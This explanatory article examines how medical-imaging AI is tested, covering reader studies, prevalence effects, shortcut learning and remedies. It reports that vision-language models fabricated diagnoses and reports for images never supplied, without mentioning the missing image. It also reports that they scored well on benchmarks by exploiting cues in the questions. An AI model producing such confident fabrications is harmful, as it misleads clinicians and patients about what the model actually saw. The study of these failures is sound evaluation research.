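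The researchers conclude only that the model performed comparably to standard care, and its results varied between the two screening groups. At a strict threshold, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers in the Swedish group but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the British group, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists, with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Combining the groups into one score for the AI and one for the radiologists would hide this difference.

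### How a reader study departs from practice

In a reader study, researchers select archived scans, settle on a reference standard and ask several radiologists to read every scan without knowing the answer. The model analyzes the same scans, so neither it nor the radiologists get an easier set. To test whether AI helps radiologists, researchers have each of them read the scans twice, with and without the model's output, usually with a break between readings long enough to forget the cases.

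*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of AI assistance that used this design. In most of them, the breaks between readings lasted from a week to six months, but in four, readers revised their first answers after seeing the AI output. Pooled sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% with assistance, and specificity from 82% to 87%. There were concerns about bias in half of the studies. The studies were also small, with a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 images. If half of 160 images show cancer, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points from the choice of cases alone.

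#### Too many patients with the disease

On average, 49% of the cases in those studies had cancer. Researchers enrich the samples with cancers because a representative sample would need far more scans to include enough of them. At a prevalence of 0.6%, roughly that of breast cancer in a screening programme, 160 scans would contain about one cancer.

Enrichment doesn't by itself distort sensitivity or specificity but, as with CheXNeXt's test set, it makes the positive predictive value a poor guide to practice. The size of the effect is easiest to work out in odds:

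$$\text{odds of disease after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If half the cases have the disease, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so 90% of flagged patients are ill. At a prevalence of 0.6%, 60 of 10,000 people have the disease. The model flags 54 of them and 994 of the 9,940 people without it, so only 54 of the 1,048 flagged people, about 5%, are ill. The model would need a specificity of about 99.5% for half of its flags in this group to be right.

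A referral hospital can produce the same effect without deliberate enrichment. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) tested commercial software on 959 men, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. The software's positive predictive value was 90.3%, little better than the 86.5% that flagging every man would have given. Its sensitivity was 91.3%, but its specificity was only 37.2%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, in a group where 10% had significant cancer, about 14% of the men it flagged would have it.

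A model's measured specificity also depends on which healthy patients are in the test. Suppose a model clears 95% of people whose scans look plainly normal but only 40% of those with a harmless abnormality that resembles cancer. In a clinic that sees nine of the first group for every one of the second, its specificity is 89.5%. A study that drew its healthy cases equally from both groups would report 67.5%, and one that used only plainly normal scans would report 95%. A test can therefore understate or overstate the model's specificity in the clinic. Human readers have their own strengths and weaknesses, so the choice of cases can also change whether they or the model score higher.

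#### Missing history and earlier scans

Radiologists at work usually know why a patient came in and can open the previous scan. A lung nodule that has doubled in size since last year is far more worrying than one that has not changed. LUNA25's *Reader Study* gave readers one CT scan per case, along with the patient's age and sex and the nodule's volume and diameter. By September 2025, 75 readers had assessed 300 lung-screening cases. They estimated the risk of cancer from 0 to 100 and chose between routine screening, a short-term repeat and immediate follow-up. The organisers' description gives no accuracy figures for readers or models. Any results will cover the assessment of nodules that have already been found and measured, whereas radiologists in a screening programme also have to find them.

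Restricting the information in this way usually hurts people more than models, since the model may have learned from single images. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared a prostate model with the original readings of radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team. The radiologists had the higher AUC (0.95 compared with 0.91), but selective verification favoured them because the study counted men with a negative MRI and no biopsy as healthy. The PI-CAI researchers reduced this problem by following patients for years, and their model still did not show non-inferiority to routine readings.

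Giving models more context might restore their lead. The 2024 PI-CAI system already used the patient's age, prostate volume and blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can rise with prostate cancer. Its successor, PI-CAI-2B, uses only images. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study protocol, describes a plan to keep that model's weights fixed and measure what clinical information adds.

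#### Conditions, readers and thresholds

Radiologists also read scans under different conditions in studies than in hospitals. In PI-CAI, they used a controlled online viewer instead of their own workstations (Diagnostic Imaging, 2024). Time limits in a study can penalise careful readers. A hospital radiologist has interruptions and a queue, but can put a difficult case aside or ask a colleague. Readers in a study also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. No one can predict whether these differences make radiologists more or less accurate than usual.

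Whether a model outscores human readers depends partly on which readers are chosen. Generalists are easier to beat than specialists, and a model can beat a group's average without beating its best members. The 2024 PI-CAI system also averaged the outputs of five algorithms, each itself a combination of networks, and needed about 30 minutes of computing per examination. Averaging cancels many individual errors, but the radiologists the system outscored each worked alone. It might have been fairer to compare the system with the averaged ratings of five radiologists.

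Two equally capable readers can score differently if they use different thresholds for calling a scan positive. In a group of 300 men, 100 of them with significant cancer, a radiologist with the sensitivity (89.4%) and specificity (57.7%) of the PI-CAI readers would find 89 of the cancers and clear 115 of the 200 men without it, for 204 correct answers, or 68%. A stricter reader with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 89% would find 75 cancers and clear 178 men, for 253 correct answers, or 84%. The stricter reader has the higher percentage agreement despite missing 25 cancers instead of 11. The gap resembles the one in SCARLET-1, but this example is not a reconstruction of that result. Radiologists keep a low threshold because they consider a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and this lowers their score on a measure that counts both errors equally.

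Comparing AUCs instead does not fully solve this, because a model with a higher AUC may be worse than the radiologists at the thresholds a clinic would use.

#### Diseases that never enter the test

A test of a few hundred scans can cover only common diseases. To collect 50 cases of a condition that appears on one scan in 10,000, researchers would need an archive of about 500,000 scans. They usually leave such conditions out, so the model's score applies only to the diseases they included. PI-CAI-2B looks for prostate cancer, so a radiologist who also noticed a bladder tumour or a deposit in the pelvic bone on the same MRI would get no credit for it in the comparison.

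### A chest X-ray test without the X-rays

The models discussed so far are detectors built for a fixed task. Vision-language models, which include general systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini, take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers usually test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about images, many of them multiple-choice. In March 2026, a team at Stanford University showed how well a model can score on these benchmarks without being given the images.

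In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first asked AI models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, across 20 categories without supplying any images. They used GPT-5 to classify a response as a "mirage" if it gave an answer without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing. Every leading model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

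In one case, GPT-5 received no image but wrote a standard report of a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke in a particular artery's territory on an MRI that did not exist. When the researchers repeated requests for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without providing one, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. Melanoma and heart attack were among its common answers. The researchers used the models' programming interfaces (APIs). Models in ordinary chat applications noticed the missing image more often, until the prompt stated that it had one attachment.

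#### Benchmark scores with and without images

The next experiment measured how much of a benchmark score depends on the image. The team took Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), and gave these four models the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images or videos. For each model on each benchmark they calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

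On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

The mirage score, which divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them, somewhat overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. A model that scored 80% on yes-or-no questions with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 877 correctly without images, or 44%, and 65.5% with them, for a mirage score of 67%. After subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both figures, GPT-5.1 still kept about 52% of its above-chance performance without images, which is a lot for a test of image reading. Gemini 3 Pro depended more on the images. It answered 38% correctly without them and 78% with them, according to the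 counts the team reported when filtering the benchmark.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find and remove questions that can be answered without the image, so they probably miss many of them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model proceeding as if an image were present uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when asked to guess, but they did not examine the internal mechanism.

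#### The text-only model that beat radiologists

In one experiment, the team took Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA without the X-rays. ReXVQA is a chest X-ray benchmark with roughly 696,000 four-option questions about 160,000 studies. On test questions it had not trained on, the model outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of its explanations could be mistaken for the reference explanations.

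The model could answer questions without seeing the scan because the questions leak information. A question about which side the fluid is on reveals that there is fluid. Some findings are also much more common than others, so the more common one is more likely to be correct. Software that writes questions in bulk can also phrase correct options differently from wrong ones, perhaps by making them a little more specific, and 100,000 examples are enough for a model to learn such a pattern. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers before it was trained on these examples, because the language model it was built from came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

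The radiologists had no comparable chance to study the question writer's habits, and *Mirage* gives little information about who they were. A model with no ability to read X-rays can score above the radiologists' average on this benchmark, so such a score is not evidence that a model can read X-rays, let alone better than radiologists do. ReXVQA has this weakness even though it is one of the best tests available for chest radiology, according to Asadi's interview with Tangermann in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre When Asked to Diagnose Medical X-Rays*.

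#### Filtering the questions

As a remedy, the team proposes B-Clean. It tests every model without images, deletes each question that any of them answers correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with images included. For three models, this removed 74% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of those in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% before filtering to 15.4% on the 240 remaining questions. Model rankings changed on two of the three filtered benchmarks.

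Those drops are hard to interpret. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so lucky guesses could account for many of the removed questions. The filter also keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on them, which is how a score of 15.4% can fall below the 20% expected from chance. The researchers say the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

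### Newer models and exam-style tests

Follow-up papers have mostly extended the Stanford result. *Hearsay* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude with the same kind of prompt. When asked about a missing picture of a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but it always declined when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead. GPT-5.4 did not show this sensitivity to a single word. So newer models still fabricate diagnoses, but a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. *Hearsay* did not examine benchmark scores, so it does not show whether newer models rely less on clues in the questions.

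It is harder to tell whether a model ignored an image that it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, treats close matches as possible signs that the image was ignored, and tests whether the model's internal activity can identify these cases. Matching answers are imperfect evidence because a model that uses the image may also guess correctly without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tries to train models not to ignore images, using blank and mismatched images as well as valid ones. The remaining errors occur mostly when a wrong image is hard to tell from the right one, such as another patient's scan of the same body part.

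Models can't use clues from answer options when an exam requires a written report. Mall and colleagues simulated part of the exam for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), a British specialist qualification. On the company's multiple-choice diagnosis questions, where guessing would earn 25%, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 82.0%. When the models had to describe the findings on 25 abnormal X-rays in their own words, GPT-5.4's median mark was 44 out of 125 and Harrison.Rad 1.5's was 73.5, while the estimated pass mark averaged 73.2. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed half of the 16 exam papers and GPT-5.4 passed none.

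The contrast between formats fits the Stanford findings, especially since a language model had drafted the multiple-choice questions. But Harrison.ai built both the exam and the winning model, and another language model marked the answers. The company also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, so the general models could probably have scored higher.

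Pass rates can also exaggerate differences. In an older FRCR format that the company also simulated, candidates had to get at least 27 of 30 X-rays right. If each answer were independent, a model that was right 80% of the time would pass 12% of papers, and one right 70% of the time would pass fewer than 1%. The weaker model would have a roughly even chance of failing all 70 of the company's papers. The general models did fail all 70, but they could still have been right about most of the X-rays.

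In a separate evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, which Mall and colleagues cite, human reviewers rated 65.4% of draft reports from the earlier Harrison.Rad 1 clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. This result is less favorable to the model than any multiple-choice score, but more informative, because the job is to draft acceptable reports.

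Selecting hard cases can lower models' scores. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 real cases that doctors had chosen because they expected each one to mislead a model. The systems passed 21% of the 224 evaluations, and all seven failed the same 11 cases. No doctors answered under the same conditions, so the study does not establish how far behind the systems were, and its pass rate is a poor guide to their performance on ordinary patients. The study also presented six cases in both multiple-choice and open form. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed in only one format, ten times in the open form and six times in multiple choice. Some of those differences may be random, since these systems can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

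### Detectors that receive only pixels

The Stanford result does not apply directly to detectors such as CheXNeXt or PI-CAI-2B, because they receive no question or answer options and so have no wording to exploit. If researchers replaced every scan with the same blank image, such a detector would give every patient the same score, and its AUC would be exactly 0.5. The 2024 PI-CAI system is a partial exception because it also took age, PSA and prostate volume as inputs. The equivalent check for that system would measure how well those three values predict cancer without the MRI.

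A high AUC from a pixel-only detector is evidence that something in the images predicts the label, but that something may not be the disease. A chest X-ray can also contain a hospital's lettering, the outline of a portable machine's detector plate, or a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis, and any of these can help a network predict the archive's labels.

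## How models come to rely on shortcuts

Hospital lettering, detector plates and tubes become shortcuts in much the same way. The feature first has to be correlated with the label in the archive, and ordinary hospital work creates many such correlations. Developers may get most of their scans of sick patients from one hospital and most of their scans of healthy patients from another. Staff use portable X-ray machines for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, who are more likely to have pneumonia. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so an X-ray taken after treatment shows the drain as well as the disease.

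The feature also has to be easier to detect than the disease. A metal letter in the corner of an X-ray has sharp edges and looks the same on every scan, while early pneumonia may be a faint haze that two radiologists disagree about. Developers often shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase subtle signs of disease but leaves a large letter readable.

Training favours the feature that is easier to learn. The size of each adjustment to the weights depends on $p - y$, the gap between the output and the label. If the lettering on a hospital's scans predicts the label perfectly, a network that has learned the lettering has a gap close to zero on almost every scan, so further training does little to make it learn what the disease looks like. The network also scores well on a test set drawn at random from the same archive, because the lettering predicts the label there too.

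### Two hospitals with different prevalence

Suppose Hospital A and Hospital B each supply 1,000 scans, with a different marker in the corner of each hospital's scans. The disease's prevalence is 30% at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 |
| Total | 320 | 1,680 |

A model that uses only the marker minimizes its error by outputting 0.30 for every scan from Hospital A and 0.02 for every scan from Hospital B. Its average cross-entropy error is 0.35, compared with 0.44 for a model that outputs the overall prevalence of 16% for every scan. Learning the marker therefore reduces the training error, although the marker contains no information about any patient's lungs.

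The AUC comes from comparing every diseased scan with every disease-free one, which makes 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 pairs. In 300 × 980 = 294,000 of them, the diseased scan is from Hospital A and the disease-free one from Hospital B, so the model ranks them correctly. It gets the 20 × 700 = 14,000 opposite pairs wrong. In the other 229,600 pairs, both scans are from the same hospital and have the same score, and a tie counts as half:

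$$\text{AUC} = \frac{294{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(229{,}600)}{537{,}600} = 0.76$$

The same result follows from a shorter formula that works for any feature that is either present or absent:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{A} \mid \text{disease}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{no disease})\right]$$

Here Hospital A supplied 300 of the 320 diseased scans (93.75%) and 700 of the 1,680 disease-free scans (41.7%), which again gives an AUC of 0.76. Within each hospital, every scan has the same marker and therefore the same score, so every pair of diseased and disease-free scans is tied and the AUC is 0.50.

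A real model would probably learn some signs of the disease as well. Suppose those signs alone give an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital. If the model combines them optimally with the marker, and the disease scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, its pooled AUC will be 0.89. The developers would report 0.89, but the model's AUC would be only 0.80 among the patients at either hospital. The marker is informative within this archive because a patient at Hospital A is more likely to be ill. But it can't help a doctor at Hospital A decide which patients are ill, and at a third hospital it may be missing or mean something else.

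### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a very similar real case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ChestX-ray14 collection, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The recorded prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used for inpatients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so some of the difference in prevalence came from the labels.

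The team rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. These are the AUCs for pneumonia on images held back from training:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

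The model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's data. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's disease prevalence scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

In Indiana, the model trained on both sources scored 0.815, well below its pooled result of 0.931, so the pooled result was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. It still scored highest of the three models there, so combining the hospitals' data did not make the model worse for new patients. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays had the pneumonia label. The 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

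Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible by building five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every group had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Prevalence at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
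| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the pooled test accurately predicted performance in Indiana. As the imbalance grew, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This widening gap is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a clue. The fall in Indiana is less certain because its confidence intervals overlap.

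A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to show left and right were especially informative, but covering them would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression probably leave traces across the whole image.

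Training and testing a model at a single hospital doesn't guarantee that it will avoid shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly separated all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

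### COVID-19 and shortcuts that survive outside tests

In the Mount Sinai study, the hospital predicted the diagnosis imperfectly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built archives in which an image's source predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because all the infected patients came from one collection and all the uninfected ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with X-rays of uninfected patients from ChestX-ray14. Their second dataset drew both groups from hospitals in one region of Spain, with uninfected patients from PadChest and infected ones from a newer collection, BIMCV-COVID-19+.

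Models trained on the first dataset performed very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the second, Spanish dataset. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, so taking both groups from one region did not remove the problem. DeGrave and colleagues then checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Performance also fell with simpler networks, and when the infected patients in the test were limited to those whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist. The second result made it less likely that the models did worse because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

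Heat maps of the models' outputs often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark left and right. Since a heat map is weak evidence on its own, the researchers edited the images directly. They swapped the letter markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. At most four of 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size changed either output as much. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where infected patients' shoulders tended to appear, raised the odds about 700-fold.

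Testing at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If men made up 60% of infected patients and 45% of uninfected ones everywhere, a model that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.575 at every hospital. Some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that such shortcuts were available at the new hospitals, not how much each one contributed to the remaining accuracy.

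Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that each hospital should contribute both infected and uninfected patients. This removes the worst case, in which the hospital alone reveals the diagnosis. But Hospitals A and B both contributed both groups, and a marker still gave an AUC of 0.76. The proportion of infected patients also has to be similar across hospitals.

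Developers can also search a collection for shortcuts before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes models that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can separate infected from uninfected patients, that property is a possible shortcut. This method detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection curated by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, supplied the infected patients that DeGrave and colleagues had paired with uninfected patients from PadChest. A collection can therefore pass the test and still create a shortcut when developers combine it with another. The test also covers only the properties that developers choose to check.

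### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A shortcut that comes from standard treatment may work at almost every hospital. Doctors everywhere insert drains for collapsed lungs, so a model that detects drains can pass a test at a new hospital. It can still be of little use, because the patients who most need a diagnosis have not been treated yet and have no drain.

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured this effect in a network trained on ChestX-ray14. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the network's AUC for a collapsed lung was 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. Because the label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, averaging over it hid the network's poor performance on X-rays without a drain, a problem researchers call hidden stratification.

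In the standard test set for this collection, 1,692 of the 2,665 X-rays with a collapsed lung, or 63%, show a drain. If both AUCs were calculated with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be their weighted average, 0.63 × 0.940 + 0.37 × 0.770, or 0.88. Someone who saw only that figure would think the detector was good. To find the gap between patients with and without drains, someone has to record which patients have them, which is tedious but doesn't require a radiologist. Non-experts have since marked the drains on 3,709 of the collection's X-rays with collapsed lungs.

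### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Many newer systems start from a model already trained on a large number of medical images and reports. The evidence so far gives little reason to think this broader training makes them less dependent on the quirks of a single archive. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Sourget and others of six models based on CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with text. All six did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without.

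Pedersen and colleagues looked inside one of these models, MedCLIP, a 2022 model trained on several chest X-ray collections. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 probes at different depths. A probe is a very simple classifier that predicts the diagnosis from what the network has computed up to that point. They trained the probes to detect a collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14, and an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung in PadChest.

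The final probe for a collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. The gap is much smaller than in the 2020 study, but it isn't good evidence that MedCLIP depends less on drains. The researchers sorted healthy X-rays by drain status too, so each AUC compares X-rays with the same drain status. A model that detected only drains would score 0.50 in both groups, just as the marker model scored 0.50 within each hospital. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program assigned them to the healthy X-rays, and when the researchers inspected five of the images, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

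The probes gave a more direct but still weak sign of a shortcut. For each X-ray, the researchers measured confidence as the distance of a probe's output from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the network's first 13 blocks of layers and then rose, most steeply for patients with a collapsed lung. Among healthy patients, confidence was higher for those with a drain. This pattern resembles an earlier experiment in which artificial squares added to images affected the later layers, while noise spread across the whole image affected the first few. But outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same confidence, so this measure doesn't show whether a drain pushed the diagnosis towards "collapsed lung" or away from it.

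In PadChest, the network's confidence that a lung was collapsed rose in the early layers, as one would expect if it had picked up noise patterns from different X-ray machines. However, the test set contained only four collapsed lungs from one of the two manufacturers, and that manufacturer's images also had an "R" in the corner. The results showed no clear sign of a shortcut for enlarged hearts, which were much more common. These findings suggest that pretraining on several archives doesn't reliably remove shortcuts, but they don't establish how much MedCLIP's accuracy depends on them. They also don't cover general vision-language models such as GPT-5.

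### Removing a known shortcut

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which changes the training data until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the two-hospital example, developers could show the network each of Hospital B's 20 diseased scans 21 times. Hospital B would then contribute 420 diseased scans and 980 disease-free ones, a prevalence of 30%, the same as at Hospital A. The marker would no longer help predict the label, but the network might memorise those 20 patients. Developers could instead keep only 47 of Hospital B's 980 disease-free scans, but this would mean discarding the other 933.

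Other methods change the network's representation, the list of numbers it computes from a scan before giving its answer. Developers can split this list into one part for the disease, $z_1$, and another for the shortcut, $z_2$, and add a penalty if one part helps to predict the other:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the cross-entropy error for predicting both the disease and the shortcut, $D$ measures the statistical dependence between the two parts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In adversarial training, a related method, a second classifier is trained to predict the shortcut from the representation, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail.

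In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods on two tasks. The first was detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with fluid or a woman without it. The second was detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificially added image defect as the shortcut. For each task, they also built a reversed test set, in which 95% of cases had the opposite pairing of shortcut and disease. The table gives the AUC for detecting the disease.

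| Method | Fluid, original test | Fluid, reversed test | Drusen, original test | Drusen, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
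| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With ordinary training, the fluid detector did worse than chance on the reversed test. The drusen detector scored 0.99 on the original test, but none of those scans had the added defect, so that test did not reveal the problem. For fluid, plain rebalancing recovered nearly all the lost performance and the more elaborate methods added almost nothing, though they helped more with drusen. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence, but the mutual information method took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with three minutes for distance correlation plus rebalancing.

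Rebalancing also left information about the shortcut in the network. A simple classifier could recover a patient's sex from the disease part of the representation 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing plus distance correlation, where chance is 50%. Rebalancing had almost the same AUC on the reversed fluid test with or without distance correlation, so a network can evidently retain information about a shortcut without depending on it much. In general, the methods helped most when the correlation in the training data was very strong.

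#### Learning from a specialist teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation from Specialist Teachers* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained the teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut. The student then learned from a larger set that included the shortcut, with an extra penalty whenever its probes at several layers disagreed with the teacher's. This penalty could discourage the student from using the shortcut in layers before the final one.

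The tests mainly used artificial shortcuts, such as noise or a small square added to every training X-ray that showed a collapsed lung. With ordinary training and a square in a fixed position, the network flagged every diseased X-ray that had the square and none that lacked it, a gap in sensitivity of 100 percentage points. Distillation reduced the gap to 8 points, compared with 2 for a network trained on clean images. On X-rays from a different hospital, distillation raised the AUC from 0.548 to 0.759. The noise shortcut was harder to remove, and the gap was still 38 points after distillation.

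With the fixed square, imitating the teacher's final answers alone gave an AUC of only 0.640, compared with about 0.75 when the penalty also applied at intermediate depths. These results are encouraging, but a square pasted onto every diseased image is much simpler than the mixture of clues in a hospital archive. Part of the method's advantage may also come from its access to clean images, which the competing methods do not seem to have used for training.

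### Shortcuts nobody has identified

Most of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. Rebalancing and the representation methods need a record of which scans contain it. Distillation needs fewer records, but someone still has to keep the shortcut out of the teacher's images. Boland and colleagues found that the student performed noticeably worse when as few as 5% of the teacher's diseased images contained the noise or the fixed square. A square that varied in position was less harmful, even at 15%.

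Some methods don't require identifying the shortcut first, but in the same experiments they worked only on certain kinds of shortcuts. CutMix replaces patches of each training image with patches from other images, so the network cannot rely on any one spot. When the square's position varied, CutMix reduced the gap in sensitivity from 99 points to 13, but with noise across the whole image the gap stayed at 99. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. With noise in 95% of the relevant images, the gap was 98 points, slightly worse than the 94 from ordinary training.

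Removing one shortcut may also lead a model to use another. Müller and Berens acknowledge this limit of their benchmark, which tests one known shortcut at a time. Collecting more scans doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025). The paper offers free software that summarises a large collection and suggests images for people to check. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

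Calling a feature a shortcut also means deciding that it isn't a sign of the disease. This is easy for a chest drain, because doctors know how it got there. A patient's sex is harder to judge. It may predict the label only because of how developers built the archive, but some diseases are more common in one sex, and a method that removes all information about sex would also discard this useful information. If the feature is a texture in the lung or bone whose connection to the disease nobody understands, removing it might make the model more reliable or delete a real sign.

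## Telling an unknown biological signal from an artefact

When a model predicts something that no expert can see in the image, it may have detected a real sign that nobody has described yet, or an artefact of how the hospital made or selected the scans. Researchers who know the disease mechanism can often decide between the two by asking whether the disease could produce the feature. Without that knowledge, they need other experiments, because either explanation could account for a high AUC.

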